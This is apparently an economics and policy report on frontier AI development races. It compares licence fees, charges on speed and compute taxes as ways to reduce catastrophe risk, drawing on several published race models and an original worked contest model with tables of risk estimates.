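| 4 | 2.66 | 1/4 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

As the number of developers grows, each becomes less willing to choose safety, mainly because it counts a smaller share of the danger. The private gain from speed barely changes. When a fee removes a rival, the remaining developers care more about the hazard they create, because they own more of what it could destroy.

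With four developers, the race reaches its maximum speed, because each developer keeps 5% of its compute for safety research and can put no more than 95% into capability. A fee that cut the field from five developers to four would therefore have no effect in this version of the model. Cutting the field from four to three would lower the probability of catastrophe by 6 percentage points, and from three to two by 22. The benchmark contest has the same pattern, even though its remaining developers speed up when others leave, while Gan's slow down.

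Two developers are still far from safe, at 53% compared with 6% at the pace they would choose together. With a single developer, the formula reduces to r, the hurdle for that common pace.

Gan assumes each developer has its own compute, which stays the same when a rival joins or leaves. If a departing developer's data centres went to the remaining developers, they would have more compute than his comparison allows for. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead assume the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and find that dividing the pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed.

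### When each developer brings its own danger

The figures in the last table assume that, at any given speed, two developers create as much total hazard as three. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the effect of competition, not to estimate the physical danger. If the danger is that a developer loses control of a system it has trained, it is more natural to assume that another developer adds danger.

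When each developer carries a fixed amount of hazard, it takes into account the same fraction of the hazard it adds, however many rivals it has. The number of developers then affects the hurdle only by changing the prize. The hurdle is about 7.5% a month with two developers, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. A fee that reduces the number of developers from five to three would therefore slightly lower the safety they choose but still reduce industry risk, as in the earlier example with five developers.

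Cutting the field from three developers to two lowers risk mostly by removing a source of danger. If the remaining two kept their speed, total hazard would fall by a third and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 60%. The slightly lower hurdle also slows them somewhat. Interpolating between the results Gan reports for different speeds gives a probability of roughly 56%, close to the 53% under the other assumption. The two versions therefore give similar industry risk when a fee reduces the field from three to two, but they differ on whether the remaining developers become much more careful.

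These numbers are illustrative. Gan chose κ to reproduce an assumed racing speed, so the three-developer row is an input, and the other rows depend on it. If a head start mattered half as much, three developers would put 8% of their compute into capability research and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would race at full speed and the probability would be 81%.

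The fit also fails for some plausible races. If the race would last less than about 13 months at the assumed speed, no value of κ makes developers choose that speed. A short race concentrates the danger in fewer months, so a developer reduces its exposure by moving faster. Gan also fixes safety research at 5% of compute, so the only precaution his developers choose is their pace.

The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The hurdle rises with each additional developer for any r and κ, as long as total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. If the value of a month also rises with speed, developers race at least as hard as they would with fewer competitors.

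### A charge on speed that matches removing a developer

The calculation below uses Gan's formula and parameters to compare removing a developer with imposing a charge on speed. Gan does not make this comparison.

A government could charge each developer a percentage of its stake for every month by which it brings its arrival forward. With three developers, a charge of 1% lowers the gain from a month saved from 2.75% to 1.75%. Because each developer counts a third of the hazard, the hurdle falls by three times the charge. A charge of about 1.1% would therefore lower the hurdle from 8.3% to 5.0% a month. For a developer with a $100 billion stake, that is about $1.1 billion per month saved.

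With the charge, all three developers stay in the race but choose the same speed as two would without it. They put 11% of their compute into capability research, the race lasts 28 months and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. If each developer brings its own hazard, a charge of roughly 1% matches the effect of removing one developer, so the result depends little on that assumption.

A charge on speed can also be raised in small steps to have a larger effect. At about 2.7%, it removes nearly all of the private gain from saving a month, and all three developers slow to the common pace, with a 6% probability of catastrophe. A licence fee can only reduce the number of developers, and it has to leave just one to reach the same hurdle.

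No government can observe months saved, however, so a real charge would have to fall on something like compute. The time saved by extra compute depends on how much developers already use for capability research. When they use half of their compute for it, one more percentage point brings arrival forward by about 0.11 months. At the slower pace, when they use 11%, one more point brings arrival forward by about 0.63 months. A charge of 1.1% per month saved therefore works out to almost six times as much per point of compute at the slower pace as at the faster one. A compute tax set for today's faster pace would be too low to keep developers at the slower one.

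### Two developers may still race

Reducing the number of developers to two does not guarantee restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can each change their speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research and institutions, advances at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the firms face a hazard rate that never falls as the gap from the threshold widens, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

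A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a number that summarises how dangerous it would be for the firms to race from the threshold. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot sustain a joint pace along the threshold. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at every stage is not. Between the two values, the firms may either race or pace.

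One of the paper's examples sets α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off pacing together. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately, because it gives up part of its lead for only a short period of safety.

A licence fee that both firms have already paid does not change any of the quantities in these cutoffs. If a fee leaves two developers in the middle range, the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress and more patient firms both favour pacing, as does a higher hazard, which makes a joint race less attractive to both firms.

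Better information about rivals also helps sustain pacing. A firm that hides a new model until release can build a lead before its rival responds, and pacing may break down if the delay is long enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay. If a developer finds it easier to watch one rival than three, a fee that reduces the number of developers may help. The paper's model has only two firms, so it cannot be used to test this.

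Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information, since in many of their cases teams take more risks once they know one another's capabilities. The results differ because their teams choose a level of safety only once, so a team that learns it has a close rival can respond only by taking more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can speed up if the other does, so each has something to lose by speeding up first. AI developers release models every few months and can respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better, except perhaps near the end of a race.

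### Where competition makes products safer

Competition can also push firms towards safety when customers or regulators punish a firm for its own mistakes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one company provides an AI model and several downstream firms build products on it. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice, for example, loses reputation or pays a penalty. Both the provider and the downstream firms can spend money to make such mistakes less common.

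A downstream firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from its rivals. The firms therefore spend more on safety than they would if they maximised their joint profit. For example, suppose that their products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and that doubling the safety data halves the accident rate. If the firms do their own safety training, two competitors aim for a level of safety about 15% above the one that maximises industry profit, and four aim for about 41% above it.

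In the same example, the safety level that each firm aims for is about 12% lower with four competitors than with two, because each has a smaller market over which to spread the cost. The level that maximises industry profit falls by more, about 29%, so the gap between the two widens. By contrast, the provider invests more when it has more customers, because one improvement to its model helps every downstream firm and it can recover part of the benefit through its fees. Overall safety can fall as firms join a small market and rise as they join a large one.

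Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so the result has limited relevance to a race among the most advanced developers. Bad legal advice hurts the firm responsible and helps its rivals, so avoiding it is a competitive advantage, but a catastrophe that destroys every developer's business gives the careful ones no advantage. The two results can therefore both hold, with competition making chatbots more polite and also making the race to build more powerful systems more dangerous.

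The model suggests that a licence fee should not apply to companies that only build products on someone else's AI model. Charging them would reduce the number of customers paying for safety improvements, and so weaken the provider's reason to make them.

### Fewer developers, more concentrated power

The main political objection to a licence fee is that it protects the companies that can afford it. Fudenberg and Koh report that critics of slowing AI development, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Their warning is about intervention in general, but it seems to apply especially to a fixed fee. In the benchmark contest, a $10 billion fee drove out two of the four developers and multiplied the profit of the other two by eight.

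If the winner of the race gains political or military influence as well as profits, a government that limits the field to two developers helps decide who might hold that influence. None of the models above includes this drawback.

Concentrated power could also make the race itself more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know nothing about capabilities, the safety they choose depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so three teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose the same safety as two teams with an enmity of 0.75. If a fee leaves two companies that each dread a world run by the other, their greater enmity could cancel the benefit of having fewer rivals. How much enmity would rise is a guess, but the example shows that the increase would not have to be extreme.

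Openness would slow the race without reducing the number of developers. Gan considers an ideal case in which every developer immediately publishes its capabilities findings, so all work from the same frontier. No developer can then get ahead, and the prize no longer rewards speed. Each developer's research also brings forward everyone's arrival and raises the shared hazard in the same proportion, so each developer weighs the whole danger against the benefit of arriving sooner.

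The hurdle falls to r however many developers there are, and they slow to the common pace. If only the reward for a head start were removed, and each developer still worked on its own frontier, the race would last 55 months instead of 69 and the probability of catastrophe would be 12% instead of 6%.

Real publication would fall short of this. With Gan's value of κ, a developer that published everything six months late would keep a six-month head start, which would raise its chance of winning against two level rivals from 33% to about 44%. Developers would also want to keep their best findings private, and foreign rivals could read whatever was published. Openness avoids the concentration that a licence fee would cause, but it could give dangerous capabilities to people outside the race who might use them to cause harm. Gan's result leaves out this risk because he treats the danger as one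 of misaligned systems escaping control.

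## How a compute tax changes how hard each developer races

A tax on compute is the closest practical substitute for a tax on speed. In the benchmark contest, where a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total compute, the tax makes every developer buy less compute without reducing any developer's profit.

### The tax in the benchmark contest

The four developers in the earlier example compete for a $100 billion prize, have fixed costs of $5 billion each and buy compute at $1 billion a unit. A tax of $0.5 billion a unit raises the price to $1.5 billion, so each developer cuts its compute from 18.75 units to 12.5, and the total falls from 75 units to 50. Each developer's gross profit stays at V/N², or $6.25 billion, which still covers its fixed costs, so none of them leaves the race.

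Each developer pays 12.5 × 0.5, or $6.25 billion, in tax, and saves the same amount by buying 6.25 fewer units at $1 billion each. The tax and the savings are equal at any tax rate because each developer's total spending on compute, including tax, is V(N − 1)/N² whatever the price. Each developer's odds of winning stay at one in four because its rivals cut back as much as it does. Much of the compute in this contest only cancels out what rivals buy, so developers lose nothing when they all buy less. The tax in the first example cut profit only because rivals' compute stayed fixed.

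The table shows other tax rates, with all amounts except compute in billions of dollars. Profit is what each developer keeps after compute, tax and fixed costs.

| Tax per unit | Compute each | Total compute | Tax revenue | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.75 | 75 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 15 | 60 | 15 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 50 | 25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 25 | 50 | 1.25 |

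A $10 billion licence fee brings total compute to the same 50 units by leaving only two developers, which buy 25 units each and grow richer. The tax is also easier to set, because its effect doesn't depend on the size of the prize, as a fee's does. If c is the price of a unit of compute and t is the tax on it, the tax cuts total compute by t/(c + t), so a tax of half the price cuts it by a third.

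Unlike the $2 billion fee in the earlier example, a tax does not push out the cautious developer, which spends an extra 20% per unit on safety. If the extra spending goes on taxed compute, the tax raises every developer's costs in the same proportion, and the cautious developer keeps its 25% chance of winning. If it goes on untaxed staff, the tax raises the cautious developer's costs by a smaller proportion than its rivals'. The cautious developer then pays $1.7 billion a unit against its rivals' $1.5 billion, and its chance of winning rises to about 28% and its gross profit from $6.25 billion to about $7.7 billion.

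### When the tax does change profits

The tax bill and the savings match exactly only if every unit of compute costs the same. Let C(x) be the cost of x units before tax and C′(x) the cost of the last one. With N identical developers, gross profit is

V/N² + x·C′(x) − C(x).

If each unit costs the same, the last two terms cancel. If later units cost more, perhaps because power or chips run short, the last two terms add to profit, and they shrink as the tax reduces compute. Suppose the price rises steadily from near zero to $1 billion for the 18.75th unit. The same tax of $0.5 billion then cuts each developer's compute to 14.6 units and its gross profit from $15.6 billion to $12 billion. If fixed costs lie between those two profit figures, at least one developer leaves.

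Bulk discounts have the opposite effect. If doubling a developer's compute raises its cost by only 74%, the tax roughly doubles gross profit, from $1.6 billion to $3 billion, and could draw in another developer.

Developers that already own their compute may hardly respond to a tax. Suppose each of the four has bought its 18.75 units and has no other use for them. The last unit adds $1 billion to a developer's expected winnings, so the developer keeps running it and pays the $0.5 billion tax. All four race as hard as before and pay $9.4 billion each in tax. Only a tax above $1 billion a unit would slow them down.

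The result depends on whether the compute has another use. If a developer could earn $1 billion a unit by serving customers, it would respond as it does in the benchmark. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, customers and other uses. Anthropic also warns in the filing that it could end up with infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs. A tax on training would probably move some compute to serving customers fairly quickly, but less easily where a company has built data centres specifically for training.

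Profits also fall if a slower race makes the prize smaller. Under the arrival-date formula in Gan's race model, cutting capability research compute by a third lengthens an 18-month race to 20.3 months. The delay is short because the pace depends on the square root of compute, and because compute keeps growing. At his discount rate of 0.25% a month, the delay lowers the prize's value by only 0.6%. The fourth developer in the benchmark would leave if the prize fell below $80 billion, which would require the prize to lose about 9% of its value for each month of delay.

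An untaxed rival would do more damage. Suppose two of the four developers are in a country without the tax. At the same tax, each taxed developer's chance of winning falls to 10% and its gross profit to $1 billion, which doesn't cover its fixed costs. Both leave, and the two untaxed developers buy 25 units each. If two more untaxed developers replace the two that left, total compute returns to 75 units, and the tax would only have changed where the race takes place. Faivre and Cen list this kind of leakage among the pitfalls of AI taxes, along with harm to innovation.

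### A slower race with less safety research

The effect of a tax on safety depends on what developers do with their remaining compute. In Gan's calibration, if three developers each cut capability research by a third, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%. If they each cut it by half, the chance falls to 66%. They would have to cut it by almost 80% to slow to the pace of a two-developer race, where the chance is 53%. If they responded to prices as in the benchmark, a cut that large would require a tax of about 3.5 times the price of compute.

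These figures assume that safety research continues as before, but a tax on all training compute would make safety research more expensive too. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute share. Cutting safety compute by a third would therefore slow learning by about 9%. Even with the slower race, the chance of catastrophe would return to about 75%, so the tax would delay the technology without making it safer. Gan does not run this experiment, and the two effects cancel almost exactly only because of the parameters he happened to choose. Still, the loss of safety research could easily offset most of the benefit of a slower race.

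Exempting safety research from the tax would preserve the benefit, if the government could identify that research. Gan's paper on compute allocation cites work showing that cloud providers can tell whether a computing job is training a model or serving customers. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, partly because genuine safety research can also make models more capable. A developer would also have an incentive to classify as much of its work as possible under safety.

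### Compute that buys both performance and safety

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by McKay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, studies this problem directly. Earlier race models, such as Armstrong and colleagues', gave each team its capability at random. In this model developers buy it. Each purchases compute at a price c and divides it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. Performance is

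p = B·X_p^β,

and safety is

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive a developer is at each task. The exponents β and α determine how quickly performance and safety, respectively, grow with compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe. At θ = 0, performance has no effect on safety, and at θ = 1, doubling performance halves safety for the same safety compute.

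Safety here means the odds against causing a disaster, so s = 9 gives a developer a 90% chance of not causing one. The probability that nobody causes a disaster, σ, is the product of these chances. A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance. If it wins and no disaster occurs, it receives a prize that the model sets at 1. If a disaster occurs, every developer loses D. The expected payoff is

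σq − (1 − σ)D − c(X_s + X_p).

Jensen and colleagues could not solve their model with a formula, so they used a computer program that starts with a guess at each developer's choices, finds each one's best response to the others' choices, and repeats until the choices stop changing. They checked each claim over a range of parameter values, and they describe the claims as robust observations about the model rather than mathematical proofs.

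Their main result on prices is that, among identical developers, a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β. To see why, substitute the first equation into the second, which gives

s = A·B^(−θ)·X_s^α·X_p^(−θβ).

Suppose a tax makes a developer halve both its safety compute and its performance compute. The loss of safety compute divides s by 2^α, and the loss of performance multiplies s by 2^(θβ), so the developer becomes safer only if θβ is larger than α. This result also holds in a second version of the model, in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

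When α and β are both 0.5, safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute, and the cutoff is θ = 1. In this example, two identical developers each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so the probability of a disaster is 19%. Each would suffer a loss equal to half the value of the prize if a disaster happened. The table shows the model's solution for a tax of half the price of compute.

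| θ | Change in performance compute | Change in safety compute | Probability of disaster after the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −35% | −26% | 21.6% |
| 0.5 | −35% | −30% | 20.2% |
| 1 | −33% | −33% | 19.0% |
| 1.5 | −29% | −35% | 18.3% |

The tax cuts total compute by about a third in every row, but the probability of disaster never changes by more than 3 percentage points. The risk changes little partly because developers adjust how they split compute between safety and performance. They protect some of their safety compute when the tax makes their systems more dangerous, and take part of the benefit as extra performance when it makes them safer.

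A compute tax makes a race less safe when extra compute contributes a lot to safety research and more powerful systems are not much harder to control. In that case, developers lose safety research that they needed, and their weaker systems are only slightly easier to make safe. A tax makes the race safer when each gain in performance makes safety much harder, because developers who build weaker systems then fall less far behind on safety.

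Nobody has measured θ well. Jensen and colleagues think a strong trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely, which favours a tax. They also cite a 2022 study of language models in which helpful and harmless models improved at similar rates as they grew, which would favour cheaper compute. θ could even be negative in markets where only safe products sell, and they give self-driving cars as an example.

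The model leaves out time. Each developer chooses its compute once, so slowing the race doesn't give safety research more months to build up knowledge. That extra time is the main benefit of slowing down in Gan's model, which leaves out the price of compute. A tax looks better than it does in the table if safety progress depends mostly on time, while the table is a better guide if progress depends mostly on compute.

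### When developers pay different prices

Jensen and colleagues also let the price of compute differ between developers. A large enough subsidy to one developer brings the probability of disaster close to zero, because its rivals can barely compete and the subsidised developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. This assumes that the size of the prize is fixed. If better performance were valuable in itself, the subsidised developer would spend more of its cheap compute on performance. A smaller subsidy can increase the probability of disaster, since a rival that is only slightly behind may cut corners to catch up.

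If one developer turns compute into performance more efficiently than the other, θ again determines which one to subsidise, if either. In the main version of the model, subsidising the less efficient developer is better when θ is low. When θ is fairly high, subsidising the more efficient one is better, because a larger lead reduces the pressure on it. When θ is higher still, it is best to subsidise neither.

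Subsidising the more safety-conscious developer is not reliably better either. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the subsidy helps when the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. If the two developers differ only a little, the subsidy can backfire because it pushes the less careful rival to take more risks.

These results also apply to taxes, because exempting a developer from a tax gives it the same advantage as a subsidy. An exemption for smaller developers would help those that are behind. If θ is high, bringing them closer to the leader could make the race more dangerous.

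In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen writes that changing prices does not seem "an especially promising way to improve safety", which is consistent with the small changes in the table. He adds that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

### The missing entry decision

Jensen and colleagues note that developers in their model cannot enter or leave the race, and they suggest adding entry and exit as an extension. A tax that changes profits may also change the number of developers, which their result holds fixed.

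No later model seems to fill the gap completely. Gan varies the number of developers but sets it himself, and compute in his model has no price and grows at a fixed rate. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can stop racing but don't choose whether to join. Choi and colleagues study when firms enter, meaning when they release their products, and find that a firm may wait too long in order to learn from its rival's experience.

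The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues comes closest to covering a compute tax. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at a critical market size, above which firms race at an expected loss. According to the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), extra resources can improve safety when there are fewer firms, because firms spend some of those resources on safety.

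A compute tax reduces developers' resources, so it should lower the risk in a crowded race and might raise it in a small one. If a licence fee cut the number of firms below the critical size, a compute tax that had been reducing risk could start to increase it. This is an inference from the model's result on resources, since its published summary does not mention a compute price.

### A charge per operation or a percentage

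A government can set a compute tax as a fixed amount per operation, the basic arithmetic step that chips perform, or as a percentage of the price of compute. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) gives a tax on the number of operations each company uses as one example of a corrective tax. The tax per operation can be the same under both designs at first, but it will differ once the price of compute changes.

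Suppose, for illustration, that the price of compute falls by 30% a year. One government charges a tax of $0.5 billion per unit of compute (a fixed number of operations), and another charges 50% of the price. The table shows total compute in the benchmark contest, with the same four developers and the same prize throughout.

| Year | Price before tax ($ billion) | No tax | Fixed charge | Percentage tax |
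|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 107 | 63 | 71 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 219 | 89 | 146 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 446 | 112 | 297 |

The percentage tax always cuts compute by a third, so developers still use almost six times as much after five years as at the start. The fixed charge cuts compute by a third at first and by three quarters after five years. It also limits the four developers to 150 units between them, because each unit would still cost them $0.5 billion even if compute were free before tax. A larger prize would raise this limit in proportion.

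The price may not fall this steadily. Gan reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, demand for compute has historically exceeded available capacity, and a shortage can keep prices high even as chips improve. If the price doubled instead of falling, the fixed charge would cut compute by only 20%, while the percentage tax would still cut it by a third. A fixed charge therefore reduces compute more when compute is cheap and the race is likely to speed up, and less when scarcity is already slowing developers down.

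Better algorithms weaken both taxes. If developers learn to train the same model with half as many operations, a charge of $0.5 billion per unit has the same effect as $0.25 billion did before. *AI Cap-and-Trade* treats efficiency as a goal because it saves energy and makes AI research more accessible. But a government trying to slow a race has to raise the charge as efficiency improves.

The two taxes also require different information. A percentage tax requires a price for compute, and a company that builds its own chips or rents from an affiliate could report a low one. A fixed charge requires only a count of operations, and Gan cites research suggesting that regulators could monitor chips to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. The count would have to separate training from other uses, because a charge on all operations would also tax the compute that serves customers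 and give developers less reason to move compute out of the race.

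## Both decisions together: a worked comparison

The small model below combines free entry from the benchmark contest with the shared danger and compute price from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. It is original to this report, and its numbers are chosen to illustrate how the licence fee and compute tax interact, not to estimate any real danger.

### A contest with a shared danger

The model adds one feature to the benchmark contest. Every unit of compute that any developer buys adds the same amount, h, to the cumulative hazard that all of them face. If the developers buy X units between them, cumulative hazard is H = hX and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−H). A catastrophe destroys the prize for everyone, but developers still have to pay for their compute. A developer that buys x units expects to earn

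V·e^(−hX)·x/X − c·x − F,

where c is the price of a unit, including any compute tax, and F is its fixed costs. A licence fee L comes off as well.

An extra unit of compute raises the developer's share of the total by (X − x)/X². It also adds h to the hazard, which lowers the value of whatever the developer might win by a fraction h. The developer keeps buying until the net gain equals the price:

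V·e^(−hX)·[(X − x)/X² − h·x/X] = c.

When N identical developers all do this, each holds X/N units. The first term in the brackets becomes (N − 1)/(NX) and the second becomes h/N. Dividing both sides by hV then gives

e^(−H)·[(N − 1)/H − 1]/N = m, where m = c/(hV).

The number m is the cost of a unit of compute divided by the damage it does. The first unit anyone buys reduces the expected prize by about hV. At m = 10, a unit costs ten times that damage, and at m = 0.01 it costs a hundredth of it.

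The same condition gives the profit. Each developer expects to win V·e^(−H)/N and pays V·e^(−H)·(N − 1 − H)/N² for compute, so its gross profit is

V·e^(−H)·(1 + H)/N².

Without any danger, H is zero and this is the V/N² of the benchmark contest.

### Fewer developers or dearer compute

Industry risk in this model depends only on N and m. The table compares four developers with two, and then with four that pay twice the price for compute because of a tax equal to the original price. The last column shows how much the price would have to rise, with four developers still racing, to lower risk as much as removing two of them would.

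| m | Four developers | Two developers | Four developers, price doubled | Price rise that matches removing two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 1.5-fold |
| 1 | 34% | 24% | 23% | 1.9-fold |
| 0.01 | 89% | 61% | 86% | 21-fold |

In the top row, doubling the price has a larger effect than removing two developers. In the middle row its effect is only slightly larger, and in the bottom row it is far smaller. This is because developers are held back both by the price of compute and by fear of losing their own share of the prize in a catastrophe, and a tax raises only the price. With four developers, fear makes up H/3 of the total restraint, which is 2% at m = 10, 14% at m = 1 and 73% at m = 0.01. Doubling the price cuts total compute by 48% at m = 10, almost as much as in the benchmark, but by only 12% at m = 0.01.

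When fear is the main restraint, the number of developers matters a great deal. Suppose compute is free. A developer that buys 1% more raises its odds of winning by (N − 1)/N of a percent, but lowers the prize's chance of surviving by H/N of a percent, where H is the cumulative hazard. The two effects are equal when H = N − 1, so each additional developer adds one unit of cumulative hazard. Risk is 63% with two developers, 86% with three and 95% with four.

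The model also helps explain why the benchmark contest and Gan's race give different predictions about how the remaining developers respond when a rival leaves. When the number of developers falls from four to two, each remaining developer buys 33% more compute at m = 10, as in the benchmark, but 14% less at m = 0.01, as in Gan's race, where compute has no price.

To match the effect of removing two of four developers, the price must be multiplied by (3 − H)/(2(1 − H)), where H is the cumulative hazard once two remain. This factor is never below 1.5, and it grows without limit as H approaches 1. Doubling the price and removing two developers have the same effect when m is about 0.72. The chance of catastrophe with four untaxed developers is then 40%, and either policy lowers it to 28%. In this model, doubling the price reduces risk more than removing two developers does if the untaxed risk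 is below 40%, and less if it is above.

That dividing line depends on the arbitrary choice to compare doubling the price with removing two of the four developers. To match the effect of removing only one, the price would have to rise 1.1-fold at m = 10 and 3.4-fold at m = 0.01. With any such pairing, removing developers becomes more effective compared with raising the price as compute gets cheaper relative to the harm it does.

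Compute is so cheap at m = 0.01 that a 21-fold rise brings its price to only about a fifth of hV. With four equal developers, three quarters of the prize that a unit of compute puts at risk belongs to rivals. A corrective tax equal to that loss would go further, at about 36 times the price of compute. It would lower the risk with four developers to 52%, below the 61% with two developers and no tax.

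Gan runs a similar experiment without a price. He supposes that each of three developers fully accounts for the hazard its own research adds, while still competing for the prize. They cut the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to about 3%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%. The fall is larger than in the contest above partly because slower development also gives Gan's developers more time to learn how to make their systems safe.

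### How a tax can attract another developer

In the benchmark contest, a compute tax doesn't change gross profit, so it doesn't affect entry. With a shared danger, the tax raises gross profit because it lowers H, and e^(−H)·(1 + H) grows as H falls. Each developer's odds of winning stay the same, but the prize is more likely to survive. This makes the race worth more to the developers in it and makes entry more attractive to a developer that had decided to stay out.

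At m = 0.01, each of four developers earns a gross profit of 2.2% of the prize. If a fifth joined, each would earn 1.2%. Suppose that fixed costs are 1.3% of the prize, so four developers enter and the fifth stays out. If the government then doubled the price of compute, each of five developers would earn 1.5%, so the fifth would enter. The risk would fall from 88.9% to 88.4%, whereas it would have fallen to 85.5% if the fifth had stayed out.

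The next table continues this example for other tax rates. The compute price is a multiple of the untaxed price.

| Compute price | Developers that enter | Industry risk | Industry risk if four had stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| 1.5 | 5 | 89.9% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 5 | 88.4% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 81.6% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 6 | 76.0% | 71.4% |
| 37 | 7 | 57.3% | 52.0% |

A tax of half the price makes the race more dangerous than no tax. The fifth developer enters once the tax passes 41% of the price, and its arrival adds more hazard than the tax has removed. Risk falls back to its no-tax level only when the tax reaches about 80%. Larger taxes lower risk further, even though they attract still more developers. The corrective tax, in the last row, brings in three new developers, who undo about a seventh of the reduction in risk.

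This effect depends on a potential entrant being close to joining. If fixed costs were 1.6% of the prize instead of 1.3%, the fifth developer would still stay out at the doubled price and the tax would have its full effect. The effect also fades when the price of compute is the main restraint. At m = 10, doubling the price raises the gross profit of four developers from 6.24% of the prize to 6.25%, which would rarely change a decision to enter.

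A licence fee works in the opposite direction. With fixed costs of 1.3% of the prize, a fee of 1% raises the cost of taking part to 2.3%, just above the 2.2% that each of four developers earns. One leaves, and the risk with the remaining three is 82%. The two charges collect similar amounts, 3% of the prize for the fee and 2.2% for the doubled compute price, but the fee lowers risk by 7 percentage points and the compute price lowers it by half a point. The fee would have to exceed 4.1% of the prize to leave only two developers, which would bring the risk down to 61%.

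### If only the winner's system is dangerous

So far we have assumed that every developer's compute adds to the danger. This fits a loss of control during training better than the case Armstrong and colleagues modelled, in which one dominant system causes a catastrophe after the race.

Suppose that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, with a hazard that depends on the winner's own compute, hx. A developer that buys 1% more free compute still raises its odds by (N − 1)/N of a percent. But it now lowers the chance that its own winnings survive by hx of a percent, instead of its share of a joint hazard. It stops when hx = (N − 1)/N, and industry risk is

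1 − e^(−(N − 1)/N).

| Free compute | Four developers | Three developers | Two developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer's compute adds to the danger | 95% | 86% | 63% |
| Only the winner's compute does | 53% | 49% | 39% |

Removing two developers lowers risk by 32 percentage points when every developer's compute adds to the risk, and by 14 when only the winner's system is dangerous. The developers buy the same amount of compute in both versions, but risk is lower in the second because the losers' compute is harmless.

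The choice of assumption changes the size of the effect of entry more than its rank relative to the effect of price. At m = 0.01 in the second version, the chance of catastrophe is 50% with four developers and 38% with two. Doubling the price with four developers lowers it only to 48%. To match the effect of removing two developers, the price would have to rise about 8.5-fold, compared with 21-fold in the first version.

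Assuming that only the winner's system is dangerous reverses the effect of a tax on entry, because one developer's restraint does nothing to protect the prize if another wins it. A higher price then adds more to a developer's compute bill than to its expected winnings. At m = 0.01, doubling the price lowers the gross profit of four developers from 11.79% of the prize to 11.75%. The change is tiny, but it means a tax pushes developers out instead of drawing them in. The warning about new entrants therefore applies only to dangers that every developer adds, whether or not it wins.

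### What current spending suggests

Nobody can observe m directly, because nobody knows how much danger a unit of compute adds. Spending gives an indirect way to look for it. In the version where every developer's compute is dangerous, the ratio of a developer's compute bill to its gross profit is

(N − 1 − H)/(1 + H).

With four developers, this ratio is 2.7 at m = 10, 1.8 at m = 1 and 0.25 at m = 0.01. Doubling the price and removing two developers work equally well when the ratio is 1.6. The developers a tax would slow are therefore those that spend much more on the race than they expect to keep from it.

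Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 allows a rough version of this calculation. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. At the offer price of $83 a share, it was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting all the shares it has promised to employees and others. A company's market value is roughly what investors expect it to earn after paying for future compute, so it can stand in for gross profit. On the smaller valuation, the ratio of commitments to market value is about 0.8.

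Some of that compute is for customers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If two thirds of its commitments also go to those uses, about $590 billion is for the race and the ratio falls to 0.54. It falls a little further at the first day's closing price of just over $97, reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

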